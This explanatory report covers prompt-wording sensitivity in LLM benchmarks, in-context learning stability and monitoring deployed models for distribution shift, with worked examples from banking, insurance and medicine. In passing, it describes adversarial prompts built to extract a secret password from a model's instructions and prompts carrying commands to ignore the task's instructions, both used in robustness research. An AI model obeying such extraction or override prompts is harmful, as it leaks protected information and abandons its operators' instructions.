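The human check also shows that individual results can change while the average stays steady. For each benchmark, annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The result was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall, and for 52% in a set of graduate-level science problems. For the other 27% overall, at least one template changed whether the model was right, but these changes largely cancelled out in the average. Hua and colleagues still treat this level of consistency as evidence that templates have little effect.

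Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure this directly. If a model answers a question correctly under a share p of the wordings, its results on that question have a variance of p(1 − p). Across all questions and wordings,

total variance = variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p)

The first term reflects how hard the questions are for the model, and the second reflects the wording. Suppose a model is always right on 80 of 100 questions, always wrong on 10, and right under half the wordings on the other 10. Its average accuracy is 85%, so the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The wording term is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or about 20% of the total. The model could still score exactly 85% under every wording if it missed a different five of those last 10 questions each time.

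Romanou and colleagues changed the wording of six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested two commercial and six open models. The table gives results for four of the models. Each figure shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost under the most harmful change of a given kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level noise | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
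|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Extra characters hurt the commercial models much less, but typos and similar noise hurt all four. GPT-5 lost more from paraphrases than any of the open models, so greater capability doesn't guarantee less sensitivity, at least with GPT-5's reasoning set to the minimum. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made some questions easier by standardising the language. Each loss is the worst in its group, so chance inflates the losses.

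Each of these losses is a gap in average score between two kinds of wording, so it lowers performance in production only if the mix of wordings there differs from the mix in the evaluation. Suppose a fifth of a company's production prompts contained noise as harmful as the worst kind tested, and its evaluation prompts contained none. Claude Opus 4.5 would score about 1.3 points lower in production (0.2 × 6.5). The spread of scores across invented wordings therefore measures volatility only if users write that way.

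There is less evidence on newer models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models whether to attend first to a living subject or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 of the questions, and two other models checked that the details and options stayed the same. On the 262 pairs of original and rewritten questions that passed this check, none of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable change in its choices.

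Wording affected scores in *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to imagine a creature from another planet and scores how novel it is. Across six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher under four wordings and GPT-6 Astra under two. Each reworded prompt had only ten responses per model, so some of the variation is due to chance. The task also has no correct answer, so a model may reasonably invent something different when asked for a "living being" instead of a "creature".

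On questions with clear answers, formatting and paraphrasing seem to matter much less than they did in 2024, as long as the scoring accepts any correct form of the answer. Typos still hurt the performance of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

### Different examples in the same prompt

Many prompts include solved examples, such as ten customer messages, each labeled with the right category. A model can learn the task from these examples without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. The choice and order of the examples can change the model's answers. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites evidence that order matters much less when the prompt contains hundreds of examples.

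Wang and Xia (2026), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, measure the effect on the whole distribution of possible answers. Take a question and draw two independent sets of K examples from the same source. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer after seeing the first set, giving a distribution p, and again after the second, giving q. In-context learning is stable at length K, in their sense, if

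the probability that d(p, q) ≤ τ is at least 1 − ξ

Here d is a distance between distributions, τ is the largest acceptable distance and ξ is the acceptable rate of failure. This definition differs from the one that measures stability by the size of the smallest harmful shift, because both sets of examples come from the same distribution. It is closer to retraining a model on a new sample of the same data.

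For the distance, Wang and Xia use Jensen–Shannon divergence:

d(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m is the average of p and q

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions runs from 0 if they are identical to log 2, about 0.69, if they have no answers in common. Suppose a model gives "refund request" a probability of 90% with one set of examples and 60% with another, with the rest going to "complaint". The divergence is 0.063, which exceeds a limit of 0.05 even though the most likely category stays the same. If the probability of "refund request" moves from 60% to 45%, the most likely category changes, but the divergence is only 0.011. A company that acts on the most likely category should therefore also count how often that category changes.

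Wang and Xia tested the definition on 200 questions per type of task, with 50 pairs of example sets for each question. On multiple-choice reasoning, the divergence was at most 0.05 in 63% of comparisons with 8 examples, 91% with 16 and 96% with 24. Allowing a failure rate of 10%, multiple-choice reasoning needed 16 examples, fact retrieval 24 and open-ended generation 32. In open-ended generation, accuracy levelled off at 28 examples, slightly before the distribution of answers stabilised.

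Wang and Xia also propose an estimate that takes less computation than these repeated queries. A separate program turns each example into a list of numbers, and the method checks whether the examples vary in every direction of the resulting space. If they leave some direction almost uncovered, a simple rule fitted to them could change a lot when one example changes. This reasoning assumes that the language model behaves as if it fitted such a rule, which is a simplification. In the main experiments, the uncalibrated method usually recommended about 1.3 to 2.5 times as many examples as were needed for accuracy to level off.

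As Wang and Xia acknowledge, a model can be stable and wrong if every set of examples leads it to the same mistake. The measure also may not hold for examples from a new source, such as messages from a different group of customers.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and changed the names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. It tested 25 models, most of them open, and reported that accuracy fell consistently on the variants. In a separate test, accuracy fell by up to 65% when questions included one extra clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

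Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the open models. The 5,000 variants come from only 100 questions, so 50 variants of one question aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence. For each model, they estimated

log-odds of a correct answer = difficulty of the original question + effect of being a variant

They then resampled the 100 questions 2,000 times to see how much the second term depended on which questions were in the set. The effect was statistically significant for eight of the 20 models. Even if no model had a real effect, about one in 20 would reach significance by chance, so some of the eight may be false positives. The other 12 may have drops too small to detect with 100 questions.

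The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues scored each question by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A question with the numbers 12 and 5 scores 1.8, and the same question with 120 and 50 scores 3.8. When they added this score to the equation, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. A model that is worse at long multiplication has a real weakness, but it may still use the right method to solve the problem.

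Golsefid tested four other models on the same 100 questions. A language model rewrote the questions, and 4,473 changed versions passed automatic checks. The table shows accuracy on the unchanged questions, followed by accuracy on changed versions that kept the original answer, weighted so that versions with more of the text changed count for more. Golsefid calls this weighted accuracy "Stability", but it measures performance, not how much a question can change before the model fails.

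| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Extra length | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

Adding irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by about 21 points but hardly affected the other three models, including Phi-4 mini, which had the lowest accuracy on unchanged questions. These drops were much smaller than the losses of up to 65% in GSM-Symbolic, although the added text and the prompts also differed. Every model did worse when the prompt also contained directives such as a command to ignore the problem's instructions. None of the four was a leading model by August 2026, when the study appeared, so the results don't show how the newest systems would do.

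### New types of problem

Golsefid also made 389 of the questions unanswerable, so the correct response was to refuse or point out the problem. The subject was still grade-school maths, but skill at calculation was no longer enough.

The four models recognised 92–95% of questions with missing information and 78–90% of those that cited fabricated evidence. On questions with an impossible premise, Phi-4 mini scored 47% and the other three scored only 7–8%, usually because they did the arithmetic and gave a number. A model that solves 98% of ordinary problems can therefore fail on nearly all problems of a related type.

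The size of this drop depends partly on the instructions. The prompt required a final numerical answer, which pushes models towards giving one even when they shouldn't. To isolate the prompt's effect, an evaluator could repeat the test with a prompt that explicitly allows "no answer". GPT-4o mini graded the responses, and Golsefid recommends checking a sample of its grades against human judgments.

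A new family of prompts can also make a forecast of rare failures less accurate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies a method that predicts the worst failures in deployment from a small evaluation that may contain no failures. The method scores how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, fits a line to the highest scores and extends that line to a larger number of prompts.

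Schwarzer and Niekum's main test used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model's instructions contained a secret password, and each prompt was designed to extract it. The score depended on the probability that the next token, or piece of text, would be the password. They used 44 evaluation prompts to forecast the highest score among 891 deployment prompts. Only 0.32% of the prompts were of an especially effective adversarial kind, so an evaluation set had about an 87% chance of containing none of them.

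When the evaluation and deployment prompts had the same mix, the average squared error of the forecast, measured in log-probability, was 3.08. It rose to 13.83 when the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others, so the typical error roughly doubled. Fine-tuning the model to make its failures easier to forecast reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59 under this shift and 61 without it. But the fine-tuning used samples of the deployment prompts, which a developer wouldn't have for an unforeseen kind of prompt.

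Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, however small the KL divergence between two distributions, their worst scores can be arbitrarily far apart once the number of prompts in use is large enough. A rare group of prompts adds little to the average difference between the distributions but can contain all the worst failures. This result doesn't contradict the total variation bound, which limits the change in average loss.

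They acknowledge that their largest models had 8 billion parameters, that most of the tasks were synthetic, and that the natural prompts came from one dataset. They also note that the new prompt sets were all of kinds used in training, and that they tested only shifts that training could sample. The password test is therefore a small demonstration of how a changed prompt family can mislead an evaluation, and its figures provide little evidence about large commercial systems.

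### Traffic from real users

In the same study, Schwarzer and Niekum tried the original forecasting method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They used it to estimate the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so the error is not evidence of distribution shift. Real prompts are varied enough that a small random sample can miss the ones that matter most.

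The most direct way to compare production performance with an ordinary evaluation is to sample recent conversations, have people judge the responses by the same standards as before, and compare the average scores. A drop reflects how well the system serves its current users, but its cause can be hard to identify because topic, length, language and typing errors may all have changed at once. Controlled tests can help narrow it down. In Golsefid's experiment, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 89% to 65% when the question was surrounded by extra material, so a company using that model should score long prompts separately.

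Conversations with several turns are harder to test, because a user's second message depends on the model's first answer. Suppose an old model misunderstands a request and the user corrects it. If an evaluator replays the recorded messages to a new model that understood the first time, the correction makes no sense. Testing with live users avoids this problem, but each model then receives different later messages. Evaluators can account for this difference by assigning users to models at random and judging whole conversations. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists turn structure, output format and available tools among the things that can still change how later models behave.

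Some systems also carry information from one conversation to another. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models use stored memories where they shouldn't, such as when a detail about one subject affects an answer about a different one. On 50 samples, this happened 36% of the time for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 68% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70% for Llama 4 Maverick. After paraphrasing, the rates were 34%, 76% and 64%. The largest change was only four cases, so the wording was probably not the main cause of the failures. An evaluation that starts every test with an empty memory would not detect these failures. Because the samples are test cases, the rates don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

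### Memorisation, difficulty or faulty questions

When a model's accuracy falls on altered problems, it may have memorised the originals or learned patterns specific to them, a form of shortcut learning. The altered problems may also be harder, or some may be faulty. More than one of these explanations can be true, and testing each one requires a separate control.

To test for memorisation, an evaluator needs new questions as hard as the originals. Any numbers in the new questions should come from the same range, and people who have seen neither version should do equally well on both. If the model still does better on the originals, it is more likely to have memorised them. In that case, the original score was too high from the start. The model's ability hasn't fallen, and its score on the new questions is a better guide to its performance in production.

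An evaluator can test whether the arithmetic is harder by having a computer do it instead of the model. Długosz and colleagues asked models to write a short program for each problem, then ran the program. The drop for phi-2, a small 2023 model, persisted under reworded prose instructions but disappeared with both kinds of program. This suggests that the model had more trouble with large numbers than with the method of solution.

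In two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the drop appeared only with the original prompt format, and large numbers didn't explain it. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data, though they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to format. Llama 3 8B often returned nothing when they asked for prose in a new format. The study covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and left out newer ones, so these diagnoses may not apply to current systems, but they show that one average drop can have several causes.

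Altered questions need a separate check for faults, ideally by people who solve them without seeing the expected answer. If 5% of the variants have a wrong answer key, a perfect model will appear to lose 5 points. Golsefid's automatic checks, which relied partly on language models, rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidate questions (21%), so generated variants need some filtering. Romanou and colleagues also had three experts examine samples of the changes most likely to alter a question's meaning. Across their checks, 99.8% of cases kept all the information needed to answer.

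### Repeated runs and model updates

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time because it usually picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A difference in results between two sets of prompts is evidence of sensitivity to the prompts only if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs on one set.

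*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B as a judge of other models' work. Changing the structure of the judge's prompt moved its agreement with the reference judgments by more than 5 points, while agreement varied by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures on 3,771 records. The prompt's effect differed for a second pairing of judge and tested model, and could even reverse on hard questions. *AgentJudgeBench* treats the 0.6 points as an upper limit on variation between runs, but three temperatures give only a rough idea of that variation.

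An evaluator who runs each test more than once can separate this randomness from the effect of wording, using the same noise correction as for monthly accuracy scores. *Brittlebench* ran each test once, so its wording term includes any randomness between runs, which is why Romanou and colleagues describe the term as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

Performance can also fall because a provider updates the model, even if users send the same kinds of prompt. The provider may do this without changing the product's name or telling customers. Volatility describes one unchanged model, so the term doesn't cover these updates. Romanou and colleagues identify their version of GPT-5 by its date, 7 August 2025. Wang and Xia's experiments include commercial models with names ending in "latest", which can refer to different versions from month to month.

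If the old version is still available, a company can run both versions on both sets of prompts. Here is an invented example:

| Accuracy | June prompts | September prompts |
|---|---|---|
| June version of the model | 90% | 84% |
| September version of the model | 87% | 83% |

The company's accuracy fell from 90% to 83%. Counting the change in prompts first, with the June version held fixed, attributes 6 points of the drop to the prompts and 1 to the update. Counting the update first attributes 3 points to the update and 4 to the prompts. The split depends on the order, as it did for changes in mix and relation, but in both orders the prompts lowered accuracy more than the update did.

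If the provider has withdrawn the June version, the company can no longer fill in the top right cell. It can still rerun the June prompts at regular intervals and watch for a change larger than the variation between runs. A fall from 90% to 87% on the same prompts with the same scoring would be evidence of an update, even if the provider never announced one.

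## Detecting harmful shift in production when correct answers are missing

Operators could detect a harmful shift by comparing a model's answers with the correct ones, but correct answers often arrive late. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that approves 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% over the next 12 months. The lender has to wait until the year is over to check whether about five of them defaulted. Fraud may become known only after an investigation or a disputed payment. Some answers never arrive. For example, a lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

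In the meantime, operators watch the model's inputs and outputs. They compare production data with reference data, which has known correct answers and usually comes from a period when the model performed well.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the population stability index. An analyst sorts cases into bins, such as income bands or ranges of credit score, and calculates

index = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

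where ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed, and it equals KL(new, old) + KL(old, new), the KL divergence added up in both directions.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name "population stability index" and the usual cut-offs to a 1994 work by Lewis. A bank does nothing if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may need to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. Lewis did not derive these numbers from a particular size of shift or from sampling error. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, note that banks use them without considering their rates of false alarms and missed changes. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2 instead of 0.25.

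When the mix of groups A and B moves from 90/10 to 70/30, the index is

(0.7 − 0.9) × ln(0.7 / 0.9) + (0.3 − 0.1) × ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27

This is above 0.25, so a bank following the rule would consider rebuilding its model. Model S errs equally often on both groups, so its error rate stays the same, while Model U's doubles from 10% to 20%. A smaller change, to 80/20, gives an index of only 0.08. The bank would do nothing, although Model U's error rate would have risen by half, to 15%. The formula uses only the data, so the index measures how much the data has changed but not how the change affects a model.

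The index also depends on the number of cases. If nothing has changed, sampling noise alone gives it an average value of roughly

(number of bins − 1) / number of new cases

With 10 bins and 50 borrowers, that is 0.18, already in the range that warrants an investigation. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several sample sizes, and the table shows how often the index reached 0.25 with 10 equal bins.

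| Borrowers in the sample | No shift | Shift with a true index of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

Small portfolios therefore produce many false alarms. Potgieter and colleagues also criticise the rule for rarely flagging the moderate shift in samples of 500. But the true index for that shift is 0.1, so an accurate estimate should stay below 0.25. Whether failing to flag it is a mistake depends on how much harm the shift does, which neither cut-off takes into account.

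They propose testing whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerance the bank chooses, such as 5 percentage points. If each bin's default rate stays the same, the portfolio's average default rate can't change by more than the tolerance times the sum of the bins' default rates. The same reasoning works for error rates. With a tolerance of 5 points, Model U's error rate can change by at most 0.05 × (5% + 55%) = 3 points, and Model S's by at most 1 point. This bound does depend on the model, because it uses the model's error rate in each bin.

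### Tests for changed inputs

A two-sample test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the old and new data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures that difference as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones, as described earlier, can also be used to test for a difference.

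With enough data, these tests detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, half of a lender's original customers are men. In a new sample of 100,000, the share is 50.5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If group B's share also grew by half a percentage point, Model U's error rate would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point.

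These tests can also miss a harmful change, because concept shift can change the correct answers without changing the inputs. Monitoring the outputs doesn't help in that case, because an unchanged model gives the same answers to the same inputs.

Average outputs can also hide changes in the inputs. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two customer characteristics that shift at the same time, one raising the predicted default rate and the other lowering it. The average prediction hardly moves, so an analyst who looks only at the average would wrongly conclude that the population is stable.

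### Estimating performance without correct answers

A change in the data does not always harm the model's performance, so several methods try to estimate its current performance directly. Each relies on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

Importance weighting gives each reference case a weight equal to its frequency in production divided by its frequency in the reference data. Suppose the reference data contains 900 cases from A and 100 from B, and Model U got 45 of the A cases and 55 of the B cases wrong. If production shifts to 70% A and 30% B, each A case counts 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 times and each B case counts 0.3/0.1 = 3 times. The weighted number of errors is 35 + 165 = 200 out of 1,000, so the estimated error rate is 20%. The same calculation gives 10% for Model S. Both estimates are correct and require no new labels.

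This works if the relation between recorded inputs and correct answers hasn't changed and the reference data includes every kind of production case. If concept shift has raised Model U's error rate on B to 65%, as in the earlier example, its true overall error rate is 23%, but the estimate stays at 20%. A few very large weights can also make the estimate unreliable, as in the worst-case tests.

Confidence-based methods estimate accuracy from the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. If a model is 95% confident in 600 answers and 70% confident in another 400, its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. Another version sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of production cases above the same threshold is then the estimate of production accuracy.

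These methods assume that predictions made with a given confidence stay correct equally often. In the invented pneumonia example, a model that learned the correct probabilities in August would be 99.2% confident that a patient with the X-ray finding is healthy. In January, only 70% of patients with the finding are healthy. Averaging the model's confidence over all January patients would give an estimated error rate of about 0.13%, when the true rate is 5%.

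Optimal transport pairs each production case with a reference case so that the total distance between the pairs is as small as possible. Each production case takes its partner's correct answer. Suppose three customers of a music service listened for 2, 10 and 20 hours last month, and only the first one cancelled. A model predicts that anyone below 6 hours will cancel. This month's three customers have recorded totals of 1, 5 and 10 hours. Optimal transport pairs the two groups in order of hours, so the customer with 5 hours is matched to the one with 10 and takes the answer "stayed". The model predicts that this customer will cancel, but its other two predictions match the assigned answers, so its estimated accuracy is two out of three.

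The estimate is right if a fault in the company's records has halved everyone's hours. But if customers really are listening half as much, the one with 5 hours may well cancel, and the model would be right about all three. Optimal transport assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not. Importance weighting assumes that a customer with 5 recorded hours is as likely to cancel as earlier customers with the same recorded hours were.

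### Population changes and pipeline faults

Input data alone often can't show whether a shift reflects a real change in the population. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks every potential customer's credit for marketing purposes, each of them gains an enquiry. They then look riskier in the data even though their actual risk hasn't changed, and a stability index can't distinguish this from a real change in the population.

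In Leest and colleagues' test on a music streaming service, described earlier, importance weighting was accurate only when customers' behaviour had changed, and optimal transport was accurate only when a fault had altered the records. The researchers simulated the change in behaviour by including more customers with low activity. They simulated a failed join, a fault that prevents a data system from matching customers to their records, by setting the recorded activity of a random half of customers to zero.

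After the failed join, many customers with zero recorded activity were still listening and had little reason to cancel. Importance weighting treated them like earlier customers with zero activity, who had stopped listening. Cancellation still depended on true activity in the same way, but its relation to recorded activity had changed. An analyst who saw only the records would take this for concept shift, though retraining would be the wrong response.

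The method that Leest and colleagues propose requires the data pipeline to log its own operation, such as whether each join succeeded, how old the stored data was and which software version processed it. The analyst uses this log to recreate current conditions in reference data. Suppose the log shows that 60% of customers' ages are missing in production and that the pipeline replaces each missing age with 33. The analyst changes the ages of a random 60% of reference customers to 33. The analyst then reweights the reference customers to match the current population, using only variables that the fault didn't affect, such as country and listening activity. Finally, the analyst runs the model on the altered data and compares its answers with the known correct ones.

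Other faults need different treatment. If the pipeline has been serving week-old activity data, the analyst gives each reference customer the data from a week earlier. If a software update has changed how payment codes become payment types, the analyst learns the new conversion from production records and applies it to the old codes.

The researchers added simulated faults to real datasets whose populations also differed between the reference and production data. The table shows the average error of the estimated F1 score, in hundredths, when some of the data was missing.

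| Data | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks from the TableShift benchmark | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Music service cancellations | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Loan defaults | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The combined method usually gave the closest estimates, both here and for other faults and measures. But assuming no change was more accurate for the F1 score on loan defaults. The typical error for the music service was still nearly 0.07, too large for an operator to rely on the estimate to detect a drop of 0.05.

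The method can also estimate how much a repair would help by repeating the calculation with one fault removed. In a 12-week illustration with five simulated faults, Leest and colleagues found that the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting the conversion of payment types would have helped most. In week 12, restoring stale activity data would have lowered the F1 score because the model would have missed more of the customers who cancelled.

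The method missed the sharp fall in performance in week 8, which occurred even without the simulated faults. The share of customers who cancelled had nearly doubled from the week before, and none of the variables the method used for reweighting captured the cause. The company would have had to wait 37 days for the correct answers.

Most of the experiments also assume that the operator has correctly identified every fault. When the researchers introduced four faults at once and left some unidentified, the estimates got worse but remained useful. They did not test what happens when an operator identifies the wrong fault, or try the method on real incidents. Production pipelines often have many more steps than those in the study, which would make faults harder to log and reproduce.

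### A detector for tabular foundation models

Some monitoring methods raise an alarm when a shift is likely to be harmful but don't estimate performance. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) developed one such method, CALD, for TabPFN and TabICL, two foundation models for tables that were trained on millions of synthetic datasets. Given a table of labelled examples and some new rows, these models predict the answers for the new rows without further training.

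CALD temporarily retrains the last part of the model to give correct answers on a small set of labelled reference rows and to change its earlier answers on a batch of production rows. If the production rows resemble the reference rows, these goals conflict, because changing the answers for one set also changes them for the other, and the loss on the reference rows stays high. If the production rows are very different, retraining can meet both goals, and the loss falls.

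Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure on 50 batches without a shift to find out what loss is normal. CALD raises an alarm if a production batch gives a loss below the 5th percentile of these 50 losses. If nothing has changed and the settings are fixed in advance, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee doesn't cover real but harmless shifts, or the main experiments, in which the researchers chose one setting using data they knew had shifted.

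The study tested CALD on 14 datasets, using batches of 128 rows, and counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 points. Seven shifts were harmful. The following comparison averages the published results in each group for CALD and two of the 15 simpler methods in the study.

| Method | Harmful shifts that raised an alarm | Harmless shifts that did not |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
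| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Watching the model's confidence | 95% | 45% |
| A two-sample test (D-MMD) | 94% | 17% |

The two-sample test detected harmful shifts mainly because it raised an alarm for almost any shift. CALD did better, but it clearly improved on watching the model's confidence only with TabICL, and the improvement was modest. On one income dataset, where the model's accuracy rose by 9 points after the shift, CALD correctly never raised an alarm, while 12 of the 15 simpler methods always did. On a bank marketing dataset, however, CALD raised a false alarm at least 98% of the time with either model.

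Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can separate harmful from harmless shifts perfectly. The model's accuracy depends on how many cases move into the region where it makes mistakes, and a monitor can't locate that region without correct answers. The same change in inputs harms only one of Models S and U, for example. Nguyen and colleagues also say that CALD isn't designed for pure label shift, concept shift or engineering errors, so an operator would need other checks to catch a failed join.

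### Deciding when to refit an insurance model

Once correct answers arrive, a team can use them to decide what kind of update a model needs. *Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025) presents such a procedure for insurers that set prices by predicting how often customers will make claims. In 2025, for example, an insurer with complete claims for 2024 has to decide whether it can still use a model built on data from 2020–2023 to set prices for 2026. Building a new model takes time and can change individual customers' prices considerably, even where the risk hasn't changed.

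The procedure first tests whether the model still ranks customers correctly from low to high risk, using the Gini score, which for yes-or-no outcomes equals 2 × AUC − 1. If the ranking has deteriorated, the insurer should consider a new model. If the ranking still holds, two further tests compare predicted with actual claims, one overall and one at each price level. If only the overall level is wrong, the insurer can keep the model and adjust its predictions. If predictions at some price levels would still be wrong after an overall adjustment, the model needs a more thorough update.

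Brauer and colleagues ran three tests on about 68,000 French motor insurance policies with simulated claims. When they raised every customer's claim rate by 10%, the test of the overall level detected a problem (p < 0.001), but the tests of ranking (p = 0.72) and individual price levels (p = 0.29) did not. The insurer could therefore keep the model and raise its predictions.

Brauer and colleagues also simulated a change in which claims rose more for older drivers. When the claim rate of a 60-year-old rose by 15%, 25% and 40%, the ranking test gave p-values of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.02. At the usual 5% threshold, an insurer would have missed the mildest change. They suggest a threshold of 32% or higher, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review, while a missed change leaves a bad model in use. At 32%, an insurer should expect a false alarm in about a third of tests when nothing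 has changed.

Changes in data preparation can also affect these tests. When the researchers split customers' records into shorter periods, the fitted model stayed the same, but its Gini score fell from 0.289 to 0.277, about one standard deviation of the score's sampling noise. If an insurer started splitting its records this way after one review, it could mistake the lower score at the next review for a decline in the model.

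### What regulators expect

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011 and is still cited in many descriptions of bank monitoring. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced the new guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) and issued it jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance covers validation and monitoring, including comparisons of predictions with outcomes. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, banks' monitoring should detect deteriorating performance and lead to recalibration or redevelopment where necessary.

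The guidance is not binding, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But KPMG's *Model Risk Management* points out that supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, on which the agencies plan to ask for public comment.

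The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of such devices in everyday use, including how to detect and respond to drift. The request created no new duties. Under a separate policy, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes, such as retraining, when it applies for authorisation. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

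Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on how much performance may vary. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. IBM describes this monitoring as a way to detect drift and unintended harm.

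These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Repairing, recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing

An operator who detects a shift should check the data pipeline before changing the model. If a failed join has replaced customers' activity with zeros, repairing the join restores the original inputs. Retraining on the faulty data would teach the model that zeros are normal, and its performance could fall again once someone repaired the join. Estimating the gain from each repair, as Leest and colleagues do, can help engineers decide what to fix first.

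Recalibration suits a model that still ranks cases correctly but gives probabilities that are too high or too low, as when every customer's claim rate rises by 10%. It also suits many cases of label shift. In the pneumonia example, a hospital that knew the new prevalence could correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. Recalibration needs far less data than retraining because it estimates only one or two numbers.

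Retraining is worthwhile when the relation between inputs and answers has changed, or when production includes cases the model has never seen. If only the mix of familiar cases has changed, developers can retrain on reweighted old data. Otherwise they need correct answers from production, and a lender may have to wait a year for them. Some operators can pay to get answers sooner, as when a hospital has radiologists check 200 randomly chosen X-rays. If the model's error rate were 20%, a sample of that size would estimate it with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell 20% from 10%.

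An operator may have to withdraw the model if its estimated performance is unacceptable and no repair or update is ready. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020, before anyone had established whether they had become less accurate. The decision also depends on what would replace the model. A lender could go back to a simpler scorecard or have staff review applications, but either could make more errors than the model. After withdrawing the model, the lender can keep running it without acting on its answers, and compare those answers with the outcomes as they arrive.
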